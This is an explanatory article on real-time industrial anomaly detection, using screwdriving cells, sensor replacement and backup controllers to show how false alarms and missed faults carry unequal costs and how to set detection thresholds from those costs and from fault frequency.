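# False Alarms and Missed Faults in Real-Time Industrial Anomaly Detection: Unequal Costs When Control Depends on the Detector

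## Detectors, thresholds and the two kinds of error

An anomaly detector is a model that scores how far current data depart from normal operation. Factories and process plants run detectors on signals their machines already produce, such as forces, torques, motor currents and positions, to try to find faults while there is still time to act. The detector gives each short window of data or each work cycle an anomaly score, which is higher when the data are more unusual. The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which someone has to choose. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, which are alarms during normal operation, while a higher one produces more missed faults, which are real faults that raise no alarm in time to act.

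Screwdriving is a convenient example because each cycle takes seconds and leaves a simple record of how hard the tool turned the screw (torque) and how far (angle). In *PyScrew*, a collection of screwdriving data, West and Deuse (2025) describe a typical automatic station that joins the plastic housing of a control unit for electric-car motors. The spindle turns slowly through the first 100 degrees to find the hole, then speeds up to 600 revolutions a minute while the screw cuts its own thread. It slows down as the screw head meets the surface, and finishes at 40 revolutions a minute with a target torque of 1.4 newton metres. Each phase has fixed limits. For example, the final torque has to fall between 1.2 and 1.6 newton metres, and the controller aborts the cycle if the screw has turned more than 2,000 degrees in total.

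Limits like these need no machine learning, and they work well for the failures their designers anticipated. In *Unsupervised anomaly detection in unbalanced time series data from screw driving processes*, West, Schlegl and Deuse (2023) argue that conventional statistical control charts cope poorly with complex and previously unseen defects. A learned detector uses the shape of the whole torque curve instead of a few checkpoints on it.

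### Learning from normal cycles

Most learned detectors are trained on few faults, often none, because factories have few examples. West, Schlegl and Deuse studied one failure-prone bolted joint in a German carmaker's engine assembly. They had hundreds of thousands of good tightenings and 96 known bad ones, which people had found by hand, tracing failures at the end of the line back to the joint. The usual workaround is to train the model on normal cycles only and flag any cycle that looks unfamiliar as suspect.

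In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) recorded 140 normal runs of a robot arm screwing together parts of a vehicle battery housing. They cut the recordings into short overlapping windows and used these to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. After training on normal windows, it rebuilds normal windows well and unusual ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the anomaly score.

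Grambow and colleagues set a threshold for each signal by running the trained model on normal windows it had not seen before and taking the largest error. Any window with an error above the threshold on any signal raises an alarm. This guarantees no false alarms on the data used to set the thresholds, but in live operation small variations in the robot's starting position caused some. Adding a margin to the thresholds would have removed some of these but made the detector less sensitive to real failures. The method uses no fault data, so it does not control how many faults the detector will miss.

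Some models output only a verdict, normal or faulty. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) compares only detectors that output scores, because a score lets each plant decide which error to guard against more. The same trained model can then run at a cautious threshold on one line and a tolerant one on another.

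### Advising a person, or acting through a controller

The response to an alarm depends on who or what receives it. *Isolation Forests and Deep Autoencoders for Industrial Screw Tightening Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes a detector designed for an electronics plant where people use hand-held screwdrivers. The detector averages its score over roughly 400 angle and torque readings per screw. The operators make the final decision. They set the threshold with a slider, see which parts of the curve scored high, and use the display to work out what went wrong.

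Grambow and colleagues' software reads the sensor stream in real time and stops the robot's motion as soon as a window crosses the threshold, without an operator checking the alarm first. An intervention is whatever the control system does when an alarm is raised, such as stopping, slowing down, retrying the step or replacing a suspect sensor reading with an estimate. An operator who gets a false alarm can inspect the screw and let it pass, but a controller connected directly to the detector intervenes whether or not the alarm is true.

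The process-plant standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 reserve the word "alarm" for signals that advise an operator. *Alarm Management*, a guide by the consultancy exida, summarises their definition as a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to an abnormal condition requiring a timely response. A limit that only triggers a control action is not an alarm. The standards also define an allowable response time, which in the OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms* runs from the signal to the operator's corrective action. Research on detectors uses "alarm" more loosely, for any score above the threshold, and this usage is more practical when controllers as well as people act on the signal.

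### Four outcomes in a screwdriving cell

Every cycle is in fact either normal or faulty, and the detector either raises an alarm or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes: a detected fault, a missed fault, a false alarm, and a normal cycle that passes quietly. The machine-learning literature calls these true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. (It is worth checking which class a paper calls positive. West, Schlegl and Deuse give that name to the good tightenings, so their "true positive" is a good screw that passed.)

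Two rates summarise how a detector behaves at a given threshold:

- The detection rate is the share of real faults that raise an alarm. Other names for it are recall, sensitivity and true-positive rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of normal windows, cycles or runs that raise an alarm.

The false-alarm rate and the missed-fault rate together make up the operating point. A false-alarm rate means little without its unit. One of Grambow and colleagues' screwing runs lasts about 17 seconds at 500 readings a second, and their windows advance one reading at a time, so each run yields more than 8,000 windows. A false-alarm rate of 1% per window would mean some 80 alarmed windows in an average good run, probably bunched together, while a rate of 1% per run would mean false alarms in one good run out of a hundred.

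Suppose a robot screwdriving cell completes 1,000 cycles a shift, and 1 cycle in 500 (0.2%) has a real fault, such as a missing screw or a damaged thread. These numbers are invented, but 0.2% is also the share of faulty cycles recorded for one of the products at the electronics plant. Rates of this order are realistic more generally. Wheat and colleagues say the rate in mass manufacturing is often under 1%, and they list a Bosch production dataset of nearly 1.2 million parts in which 0.6% are faulty.

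The cell's engineers are considering two thresholds for the same detector. Setting A detects 90% of faults and raises false alarms on 1% of normal cycles. Setting B has a lower threshold, detects 98% of faults, and raises false alarms on 5% of normal cycles. An average shift contains 2 faulty cycles and 998 normal ones, so setting A catches 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 faults and raises 0.01 × 998, or about 10, false alarms. Setting B catches 1.96 faults and raises about 50 false alarms.

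| Average per shift | Setting A | Setting B | Detector that never alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 1.8 | 1.96 | 0 |
| Faults missed | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2 |
| False alarms | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 4% | undefined |
| Share of cycles judged correctly | 99.0% | 95.0% | 99.8% |

These figures are long-run averages. If faults occur independently, about one shift in seven has no faults, and every alarm in such a shift is false.

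The last row is accuracy, the most familiar score in machine learning. It ranks the three options in a useless order because, when faults are this rare, it mostly counts the normal cycles that the detector left alone. A detector that never alarms is right about all 998 normal cycles and wrong about only the 2 faulty ones, so it is 99.8% accurate. Setting B, which misses the fewest faults, comes last. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) shows the same problem with 1 positive case in 100. A rule that never predicts a positive scores 99.0%, while a model that finds 80 of the 100 positives in the test set scores 94.9%.

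### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. At 15% for setting A it looks poor for a detector that catches nine faults in ten and disturbs only one normal cycle in a hundred. The reason is that normal cycles outnumber faulty ones by 499 to 1, so even a small percentage of them swamps the real faults. Write *p* for the fault frequency, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate. Then

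precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

The numerator is the share of all cycles that are faulty and raise an alarm, and the denominator is the share that raise an alarm for any reason. For setting A this is 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.00998), so about 15% of alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.18% of normal cycles, which is fewer than two false alarms a shift.

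Precision therefore depends on both the detector and where it runs. This matters whenever someone tests a detector on laboratory data. *Detecting Faults during Automatic Screwdriving* (Leporowski, Tola and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of 2,045 robot screwdriving operations, with staged faults such as missing screws, damaged screws and a stray washer under the head. Faults make up 30.5% of the operations, a sensible share for research, since a model needs examples. If setting A kept the same two rates on a test set with that mix, its precision would be about 98% by the formula, compared with 15% for the same detector and threshold in the cell.

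Researchers can rarely measure this effect directly, because checking every alarm requires an independent record of what happened. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found such a record outside industry. Their detector scanned stock-index futures prices for the jumps that follow economic announcements, and official calendars showed which detections were real. Precision averaged 95.5% on two sets of candidate dates where all or most dates had an announcement, but was 18.3% on a third set where about one date in ten had one. Using the third set's own detection rate, the formula predicted 17.7%.

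The detector in that study was crude, with a false-alarm rate of 36% per empty date. Its precision was still perfect on the first set of dates, because every candidate was real and a false alarm was impossible. An engineer can learn almost nothing about false alarms from a test with hardly any normal cases.

### The ROC curve

Settings A and B are two of many possible threshold settings. When the threshold is so high that nothing crosses it, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both zero. As the threshold falls, both rates rise until every cycle raises an alarm and both reach 100%. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A good detector's curve rises steeply at the left because it detects many faults while raising few false alarms. Setting A has a false-alarm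 rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, and setting B has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 98%.

The ROC curve does not depend on how often faults occur, because one axis is calculated only from faulty cycles and the other only from normal ones. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives this formally. Baygin and colleagues checked it by repeating every negative case in a balanced test set 99 times, which cut the share of positives from 50% to 1%. The two ROC curves were identical. The curve is therefore the part of a test result that has some chance of carrying over from laboratory to factory, provided the faults and normal cycles there resemble those in the test.

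That proviso matters because a detector has a different curve for each kind of fault. A common summary is the area under the curve. An area of 1 means that every fault scores above every normal case, and random scores would give 0.5. On the battery housing, Grambow and colleagues measured 0.97 for a misaligned screwdriver, 0.96 for a blocked hole, 0.84 for a missing thread, and 0.52 for a missing screw. But Leporowski and colleagues, who trained on the screwdriver's own torque readings and labelled examples of each fault, found the missing screw the easiest fault to recognise. A figure like setting A's 90% is therefore an average over whatever faults occur in the cell, and it can hide one kind that the detector hardly ever catches.

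Even a complete and trustworthy curve only shows which operating points are available. Moving the cell from A to B cuts missed faults from one every five shifts to one every twenty-five, but adds about 40 false alarms per shift, or roughly 250 for each extra fault caught. That seems a poor trade if the missed fault is a loose screw that a later inspection will catch anyway. It may be a very good one if the screw is in a brake assembly and a false alarm takes only a few seconds to deal with. Choosing between the settings therefore requires a cost for each false alarm and each missed fault, as well as the counts.

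## What an alarm sets in motion and what each error costs

The cost of a detection error is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the detector had been right. For a false alarm, that is the difference between a normal cycle that the controller interrupted and the same cycle left alone. For a missed fault, it is the difference between a faulty cycle that ran on and the same cycle with an intervention. Counting all the damage a fault does, including damage that no alarm would have prevented, overstates the cost of a missed fault.

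Suppose a damaged screw strips the thread in a plastic housing (the prices here are invented). If the detector catches the fault, the plant loses the housing (20 euros) and some production time while the cell stops (5 euros). If the detector misses it, the plant fits another 60 euros' worth of electronics before the final test rejects the unit. The missed fault therefore costs 80 − 25 = 55 euros, because the plant would have lost 25 euros even if the detector had caught it. If the final test came immediately after the screwdriving station, the plant would lose 20 euros without the alarm and 25 with it, so even a correct alarm would leave it 5 euros worse off.

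Both costs therefore depend on the intervention, and on how much it can still change.

### Stopping the machine

When Grambow and colleagues' detector raises a false alarm, the robot arm halts with a good screw halfway into the battery housing. Someone then has to check for a fault, finish or remove the screw, return the arm to its starting position and restart the cycle. If the screw cuts its own thread, driving it twice may weaken the joint, so the plant may scrap the part to be safe.

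After a missed fault, the robot keeps pushing or turning. In a small example from *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), a camera-based detector raised no alarm when a robot arm's gripper hit the door handle it was reaching for. An industrial arm that keeps moving after a collision can bend its tool, crack the part or injure someone nearby.

Some cells clear the fault themselves. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a motor-assembly station that stops when it detects a motor of the wrong size, removes it and resumes. A false alarm removes a good motor. A missed fault sends the wrong motor on to cable insertion and soldering, where the station wastes work on a part the plant cannot use.

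The cost of a false stop depends mostly on how long it lasts. In the screwdriving cell of the previous section, moving from setting A to setting B added about 40 false alarms a shift. These take up 20 minutes of production if the cell restarts itself in 30 seconds, but nearly seven hours of an eight-hour shift if a technician needs ten minutes for each. Published downtime figures are little help in estimating the cost of one short stop. For example, NVIDIA (2026), introducing software for factory automation, cites only a yearly total, a Siemens estimate that unplanned downtime costs an average large plant in the surveyed sectors $253 million a year.

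Stopping also assumes that a stationary machine is a safe one. In process plants especially, an unnecessary shutdown can create hazards of its own.

### Replacing a suspect sensor reading

Some equipment has to keep running, and its controller needs a value for every sensor at every step. For such equipment, the detector can compare each reading with a prediction made from other signals. If the two differ by more than the threshold, the controller receives the prediction instead.

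When a sensor fault goes undetected in such a system, the controller transfers the sensor's error to the plant. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes this in a device that splits water using electric current. The measured current is the true current plus the sensor fault plus noise, and the controller adjusts the device until the measured current reaches its target. If the sensor reads 10 amperes too high, the true current therefore settles 10 amperes too low, while the reading matches the target. The consequences can be worse in a machine that needs constant correction to stay stable. Feedback control absorbs some sensor noise, as *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, explains, but faulty feedback may cause a stabiliser to overcompensate and shake the machine.

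After a false alarm, the controller discards a good reading and acts on the prediction. This does almost no harm if the prediction is accurate. But false alarms are most likely when the plant is running in a legitimate and unusual way, such as making a new product, and a predictor trained on ordinary operation is likely to be least accurate then. Estimates based on its average accuracy can therefore understate the harm from false alarms.

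*Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) takes both errors into account when working out which sensor is faulty. The method replaces each suspect reading with an estimate and checks whether a separate relationship among the measurements then fits better. It chooses the measurements for this check by scoring each combination on recorded data. A combination scores higher if replacing a faulty reading improves the fit, and lower if replacing a healthy reading changes the fit at all.

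### Switching to a backup controller

A third option is to keep the machine running under a different controller. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as having three components: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects between the two controllers. The monitor's switching rule has to suit the machine, and an anomaly score can be one of its inputs.

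A false alarm here switches the machine from the complex, better-performing controller to the safer one. The machine keeps working, perhaps more slowly or less precisely, until the monitor switches back. The version in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the system is safe and stable. Without a rule for switching back, one false alarm could keep the machine on the safer controller for the rest of the shift. These losses are large enough that designers try to reduce them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites a variant in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks.

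After a missed fault, the unverified controller keeps control of the machine as it approaches an unsafe condition. The backup can recover the machine only from some states, so an alarm that comes after the machine has left those states also counts as a missed fault.

### What enters each cost

For a false alarm, the bill includes:

- production lost during the stop and while the line returns to speed
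- good parts that the interruption spoils or the system discards
- labour for inspection and restarting
- wear from abrupt stops and starts
- poorer performance while a backup controller or a predicted reading is in use.

Repeated false alarms also make people trust the detector less, which raises the cost of later faults.

A missed fault can damage the tool, the part or the machine, and it can injure people. It can also pass a defect downstream, where each later station does more work on a product that will fail. The net cost of a missed fault is the total of these losses minus the cost of the intervention that a correct alarm would have triggered.

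False alarms are usually frequent and similar to one another, so a plant can time a few dozen and take an average. Missed faults are rare, and their costs vary enormously. Wheat and colleagues note that a missed paint bubble may disappoint a customer, while missed bacteria in food may put one in hospital. Costs can differ this much even within one factory, where a detector may check for both scratched covers and loose safety-critical screws, and a single average for all missed faults can hide the difference.

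### How a second inspection can reverse the priorities

The costs also depend on what comes after the detector. Wheat and colleagues describe two layouts that follow an automated inspection with a second, more accurate one. In the first, the line discards every product that raises an alarm, and the second inspection checks the rest. In the other, products that pass leave the line immediately, and the second inspection checks the ones that raised an alarm.

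The table shows the effect for the two settings from the screwdriving cell, assuming 1,000 products a shift, two of them faulty on average, and a second inspection that makes no mistakes.

| Second inspection checks | Average per shift | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products that passed | Good products discarded | 10 | 50 |
| | Faulty products shipped | 0 | 0 |
| | Second inspections | 988 | 948 |
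| Products that raised an alarm | Good products discarded | 0 | 0 |
| | Faulty products shipped | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| | Second inspections | 12 | 52 |

Both layouts use the same detector with the same two settings. In the first layout, setting A is better unless inspections are very expensive. Setting B discards 40 more good products and ships no fewer faulty ones, because the second inspection catches the faulty products that setting A misses. In the other layout, setting B ships one faulty product every 25 shifts instead of one every five, but requires 40 extra inspections a shift. Those inspections are clearly worthwhile for a brake part but may not be for a decorative cover.

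Second inspections are imperfect in practice. If one catches 95% of the faults that reach it, the other 5% get through, so missed faults still do a little harm even in the first layout. NVIDIA's design for a circuit-board line resembles the other layout. An alert from optical inspection leads to a second inspection, after which a robot takes the board to rework and software investigates the cause. If a false alarm gets past the second inspection, the robot takes a good board to rework and the software investigates a fault that doesn't exist.

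### Choosing the threshold by its effect on control

The harm an alarm does can change from one moment to the next. *Application-Aware Anomaly Detection of Sensor Measurements in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghafouri, Laszka and Koutsoukos, 2018) bases a method on this. The controller chooses the action that maximises utility, a measure of how well the system is doing its job. After an alarm, a prediction replaces the sensor's measurement. The loss from a detection error is the utility of the best action minus the utility of the action the controller took.

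The rule for one sensor has a short derivation. Let *m* be the measurement and *e* the predicted value. Let *U*(*x*) be the action the controller chooses when it receives the value *x*, and *J*(*x*, *u*) the utility of action *u* when the true value is *x*. Ghafouri and colleagues assume that *m* is the best available value if the sensor is healthy, and *e* if it is faulty.

Suppose the detector raises an alarm. The controller then takes action *U*(*e*). The only possible error is a false alarm, in which case the true value was *m* and the best action was *U*(*m*). The loss is

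*L*<sub>false</sub> = *J*(*m*, *U*(*m*)) − *J*(*m*, *U*(*e*)).

Now suppose it raises no alarm. The controller takes action *U*(*m*), and the only possible error is a missed fault. The true value was then *e*, so the loss is

*L*<sub>missed</sub> = *J*(*e*, *U*(*e*)) − *J*(*e*, *U*(*m*)).

The method weights each loss by the corresponding error rate. With *F* for the false-alarm rate and *D* for the detection rate, as before, the detector should raise an alarm when

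*F* × *L*<sub>false</sub> ≤ (1 − *D*) × *L*<sub>missed</sub>.

Setting the threshold just below the gap between *m* and *e* produces an alarm, and setting it equal to the gap produces none. Only these two values need checking, because any lower threshold would produce the same alarm with a higher false-alarm rate, and any higher one would also produce no alarm but miss more faults. The threshold therefore changes at every time step.

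Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate the rule with a traffic light that gives green to whichever direction will release more waiting traffic. The north–south demand is 15. The east–west sensor reads 30, but nearby sensors predict 10. The controller gives green to east–west if it uses the reading and to north–south if it uses the prediction. If the detector raises a false alarm, the light releases 15 when it could have released 30, a loss of 15. If it misses a fault, the light releases 10 when it could have released 15, a loss of 5. They conclude that the controller should keep the reading.

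If the north–south demand is 25 instead, a false alarm causes a loss of 5 and a missed fault a loss of 15, and the controller should use the prediction. The east–west reading is equally unusual in both cases, since it differs from the prediction by 20. In another case, the reading is 30, the prediction is 25 and the north–south demand is 15. East–west gets the green either way, so neither error causes a loss.

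These worked cases omit the error rates, which amounts to assuming that they are equal. In the first case, the loss from a false alarm is three times the loss from a missed fault, so the answer reverses once the missed-fault rate is more than three times the false-alarm rate. Setting A has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a missed-fault rate of 10%, so the weighted losses are 0.15 and 0.5, and the rule results in an alarm. The rule also omits the fault frequency. *F* is the share of healthy readings that raise an alarm, not the probability that this sensor is healthy. If a sensor seldom fails, omitting the fault frequency makes the rule discard good readings too often.

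### Why many sensors make the problem hard

With several sensors, the method searches for the combination of possible false alarms and missed faults that gives the largest weighted loss. Each sensor's result is either right or wrong, so 20 sensors give about a million combinations. The controller chooses its action based on all the readings, so the losses from individual errors cannot simply be added up. Two errors that are harmless separately may cause a large loss together.

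Ghafouri and colleagues prove that finding the worst combination is NP-hard, meaning that a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known ones. They start from a problem known to be hard, which is to decide whether a network of points and links contains *k* points with no links between them. They turn each point into a sensor and define the utility so that a set of false alarms causes a loss of *k* (times a fixed probability) only if it corresponds to *k* unlinked points. Anyone who could quickly find the worst loss could therefore quickly solve the network problem. The problem is already this hard when the thresholds are fixed, before any search for better ones.

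Their practical algorithm starts from perfect detection and repeatedly adds the single error that raises the loss most, stopping when no addition raises it. It is fast but can overlook two errors that do harm only together. Systems small enough to check every combination avoid this problem. In the traffic example, each junction has four critical sensors and its own utility, so there are only 16 combinations.

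### The traffic-signal results and later work

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid of nine junctions. They trained a linear predictor for each critical sensor on two hours of simulated traffic, using eight nearby sensors. In the two-hour evaluation, sensors could overcount by 3–7%, undercount by 7–13% or return noisy values, each with a probability of 0.05. The application-aware thresholds ranged from 1.3 to 26.5, with a mean of 5.6, and produced a false-alarm probability of 0.047. The researchers compared the method with a conventional detector whose fixed threshold of 3.9 produced the same false-alarm probability.

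The application-aware detector released more traffic in most of the 12-minute periods, and the conventional one did slightly better in one. Ghafouri and colleagues show the gain only on a graph, without giving an overall number. The comparison is still informative because it holds the false-alarm probability constant, so any advantage has to come from which readings the detector replaced and when. However, it is a single simulation, and it measures success with the same utility that the method optimises.

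*Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) examined whether wrong decisions change the physical result. It simulated 20 building zones in which a controller increases ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. An ideal controller received the true concentration, and an ordinary one received readings with noise, drift and gaps. Their decisions differed 2.59% of the time, and the ordinary controller's errors were split almost equally between unnecessary and missed interventions. Yet energy use was practically identical, and average comfort on a 100-point scale was 84.338 with the ordinary controller and 84.340 with the ideal one.

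Carbon dioxide changes slowly, so one wrong 15-minute decision has little effect. Many of the wrong decisions also came when the concentration was near the limit and either action was reasonable. Neither condition holds for a robot about to hit something. The simulated drift had no consistent direction, and Saad Saoud notes that a lasting bias might do more damage.

The same study tested a "fault-aware" controller that smoothed the readings and rejected implausible ones. It disagreed with the ideal controller more often, 6.31% of the time, because smoothing over three readings delayed its response. Comfort was also slightly worse, even though the sensor data was cleaner.

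*Global Task-aware Fault Detection, Identification For On-Orbit Multi-Spacecraft Collaborative Inspection* (2025) similarly judges faults by their effect on a task that several spacecraft share. In its simulations, one actuator fault improved the group's performance and another reduced it. But this approach is far from universal. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026), which presents a detector for computer-controlled machines, still sets its threshold by the F1 score, an average of precision and detection rate that does not reflect what the controller does next.

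### When the controller hides the fault

In a feedback loop, the controller both responds to the detector and affects the data the detector analyzes. If a cooling valve partly sticks, for example, the controller opens it further until the temperature is back on target. A detector that monitors only the temperature may then miss the fault.

Roohi (2021) analyses this in *Control and Alarm Systems Interplay and Co-design*, a doctoral thesis. For a signal with normally distributed noise, how well a threshold can separate faulty from normal operation depends on

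*d* = (shift in the average caused by the fault) / √(normal variance + faulty variance).

The area under the ROC curve is the standard normal probability of a value below *d*. Tighter control makes faults easier to detect by reducing the noise, but harder to detect by reducing the shift a fault causes. Suppose a fault shifts a temperature by 2 degrees and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree. Then *d* is 1.41 and the area is 0.92. If a better controller reduces the shift to 0.5 degrees and the noise to 0.8, the area falls to 0.67.

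Many industrial controllers include integral action, which keeps adjusting the command until the average error is zero. Once such a controller has settled after a constant actuator fault, the average of the controlled variable is back to normal, so no fixed threshold on that average can separate faulty from normal operation.

One remedy is to design the controller and the alarm together. Roohi did this for a simulated system of three heat exchangers that cool petroleum with water, with a fault in the water valve. Giving up a little control performance reduced both false alarms and missed faults. Plants may be reluctant to accept even slightly worse control for the sake of an alarm. The thesis's alternative is to include the controller's commands in the data. If the valve delivers 10 units less than the controller requests, the controller ends up requesting 10 more. The temperature returns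 to normal, but the command stays 10 units higher. Roohi's alarm filter combines the temperature and the command into one score.

The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test, includes faults that can persist after an alarm clears. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) describes one in which the water entering a condenser suddenly changes temperature, the control loops compensate, and the separator temperature returns to normal in about ten hours. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) calls such disturbances "back-to-control" faults. The measurements recover, but some of the variables that the controller adjusts stay abnormal. A recovery routine that resumes normal operation when the alarm clears may therefore do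 so while the fault is still present.

Watching a command on its own may not be enough either. In *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026) simulated a severe loss of one feed to the same plant and measured how the reactor pressure and a cooling valve responded to a small test signal. Each response stayed within the range that covers 95% of normal operation, so separate checks missed the fault. A test that combined three responses clearly separated the faulty runs from the normal ones and did not react to a harmless change in cooling-water temperature. An established multivariate statistic also rose during the feed loss. The combined test needed ten hours of data per run, so it is a diagnostic tool rather than a real-time detector.

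A fault that the controller fully compensates for may cause no loss at first, since the product is still good. The danger is that compensating uses up the controller's reserve. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew drones with deliberately damaged propeller blades. With 10% of a blade missing, the drone followed almost the same path as an undamaged one. At 15% it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and near 30% it did so consistently.

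The damage did appear in the rotor speeds, which the controller adjusts. As the damage increased, each speed reading became more similar to the previous one. The probability that a damaged drone scored higher on this similarity than an undamaged one (the area under the ROC curve) was 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%. The rotor speeds therefore give some warning, but it is weak at the stage when it would be most useful.

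### When a false alarm changes the next reading

An intervention also changes the data the detector receives afterwards. For example, an oven might be at its target of 80 degrees with a healthy sensor, a prediction of 77 and a threshold of 2.5. The 3-degree gap raises a false alarm, so the controller switches to the prediction and adds heat. If the prediction comes from other sensors that warm up with the oven, it rises to 80 while the true temperature rises to 83. The gap is still 3 degrees, so the alarm stays on and the controller holds the oven at the wrong temperature indefinitely. If the prediction does not respond to the heater, the controller keeps adding heat until something else stops it. By then the sensor reading is far from normal, and the false alarm looks like a true one in the record.

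A false stop can similarly make another more likely. A robot that restarts after a false alarm may start from a slightly different position, and small variations in starting position triggered false alarms in Grambow and colleagues' live runs. A false-alarm rate measured on recorded data does not include these repeats, because alarms do not stop the machine there.

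## Setting the threshold from costs and fault frequency

An alarm is worth raising when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the loss it is likely to cause. Both likelihoods depend on how often faults occur, which the traffic-light rule in the previous section left out. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the standard rule that includes fault frequency.

### The rule for a single cycle

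Suppose a detector turns its score for a screwdriving cycle into a probability *q* that the cycle is faulty. Let *C*<sub>FA</sub> be the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>miss</sub> the extra cost of missing a fault instead of catching it. If the controller stops the cell, it makes an error with probability 1 − *q*, at an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*C*<sub>FA</sub>. If it lets the cycle run, the expected cost is *qC*<sub>miss</sub>. Stopping is cheaper when (1 − *q*)*C*<sub>FA</sub> < *qC*<sub>miss</sub>, which rearranges to

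*q* > *C*<sub>FA</sub> / (*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>).

If a false stop costs 40 euros and a missed fault costs 4,000 (invented prices, like the others for this cell), the controller should stop a cycle when the probability of a fault exceeds 40/4,040, or about 1%. It should therefore stop even a cycle that is 98% likely to be normal. The threshold would be 50% only if the two errors cost the same. Elkan gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

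Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, define the costs differently but reach the same rule. In their version, an intervention costs *C* whether or not the fault is real, an uncaught fault costs *L*, and the threshold is *C*/*L*. The two versions agree because *C*<sub>miss</sub> is then *L* − *C*. If a stop costs 40 euros and an uncaught fault 100, *C*<sub>miss</sub> is 60 and the threshold is 40%. An engineer who used 100 for *C*<sub>miss</sub> would get 40/140, or 29%, and stop the cell too often.

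The rule needs a calibrated *q*, meaning, for example, that about 2% of the cycles given a probability of 2% should turn out to be faulty. An autoencoder's reconstruction error is not a calibrated probability. Even a calibrated probability becomes wrong if the detector moves to a place where faults are rarer. Elkan derives the correction, which is simplest in odds, *q*/(1 − *q*). These odds change in proportion to the prior odds of a fault, which are the odds before seeing the cycle's data. Leporowski and colleagues' screwdriving dataset has 30.5% faults, and the cell has 0.2%. A cycle with a 50% probability of a fault in the dataset would have a probability of only about 0.45% in the cell, provided that faulty and normal cycles look the same in both places. That is below the 1% threshold, so the controller should let the cycle run.

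Some designers add a margin for uncertainty. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the cost rule to computer-security alerts, but also escalates uncertain alerts that fall slightly below the threshold. This is hard to justify on expected cost alone. If *q* could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1%, the calculation uses only its average, and the threshold already accounts for the cost of a missed fault.

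### The same rule on the ROC curve

A detector without calibrated probabilities still has a ROC curve, and the costs pick out a point on it. With *p* for the fault frequency, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the expected cost of errors per cycle is

*p*(1 − *D*)*C*<sub>miss</sub> + (1 − *p*)*FC*<sub>FA</sub>.

Lowering the threshold a little raises *D* by a small amount d*D* and *F* by d*F*. This saves *pC*<sub>miss</sub>d*D* in missed faults and adds (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FA</sub>d*F* in false alarms. The change pays for itself as long as

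d*D*/d*F* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*C*<sub>FA</sub>/*C*<sub>miss</sub>).

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which normally falls as the threshold does, so the engineer should keep lowering the threshold until the slope reaches the value on the right. In *A cost-sensitive approach for managing intrusion alerts in OT environments*, Howe, Morin and colleagues use the same condition for intrusion alarms in industrial control networks. Their slope has a minus sign because they plot missed attacks instead of detected ones.

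The two rules are equivalent. The slope at a given threshold is how many times more likely a faulty cycle is to produce that score than a normal cycle is. Multiplying the slope by the fault odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), gives the odds that a cycle with that score is faulty. A calibrated *q* therefore already accounts for the fault frequency, and an engineer who uses it should not correct for frequency again.

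### The screwdriving cell in euros

The table shows the cost of the cell's average shift, which has 2 faulty cycles and 998 normal ones, at two settings. Setting A detects 90% of faults with a 1% false alarm rate, and setting B detects 98% with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Average cost per shift (euros) | No detector | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False stops, at 40 each | 0 | 399 | 1,996 |
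| Missed faults, at 4,000 each | 8,000 | 800 | 160 |
| **Total** | **8,000** | **1,199** | **2,156** |
| Missed faults, at 40,000 each | 80,000 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| **Total** | **80,000** | **8,399** | **3,596** |

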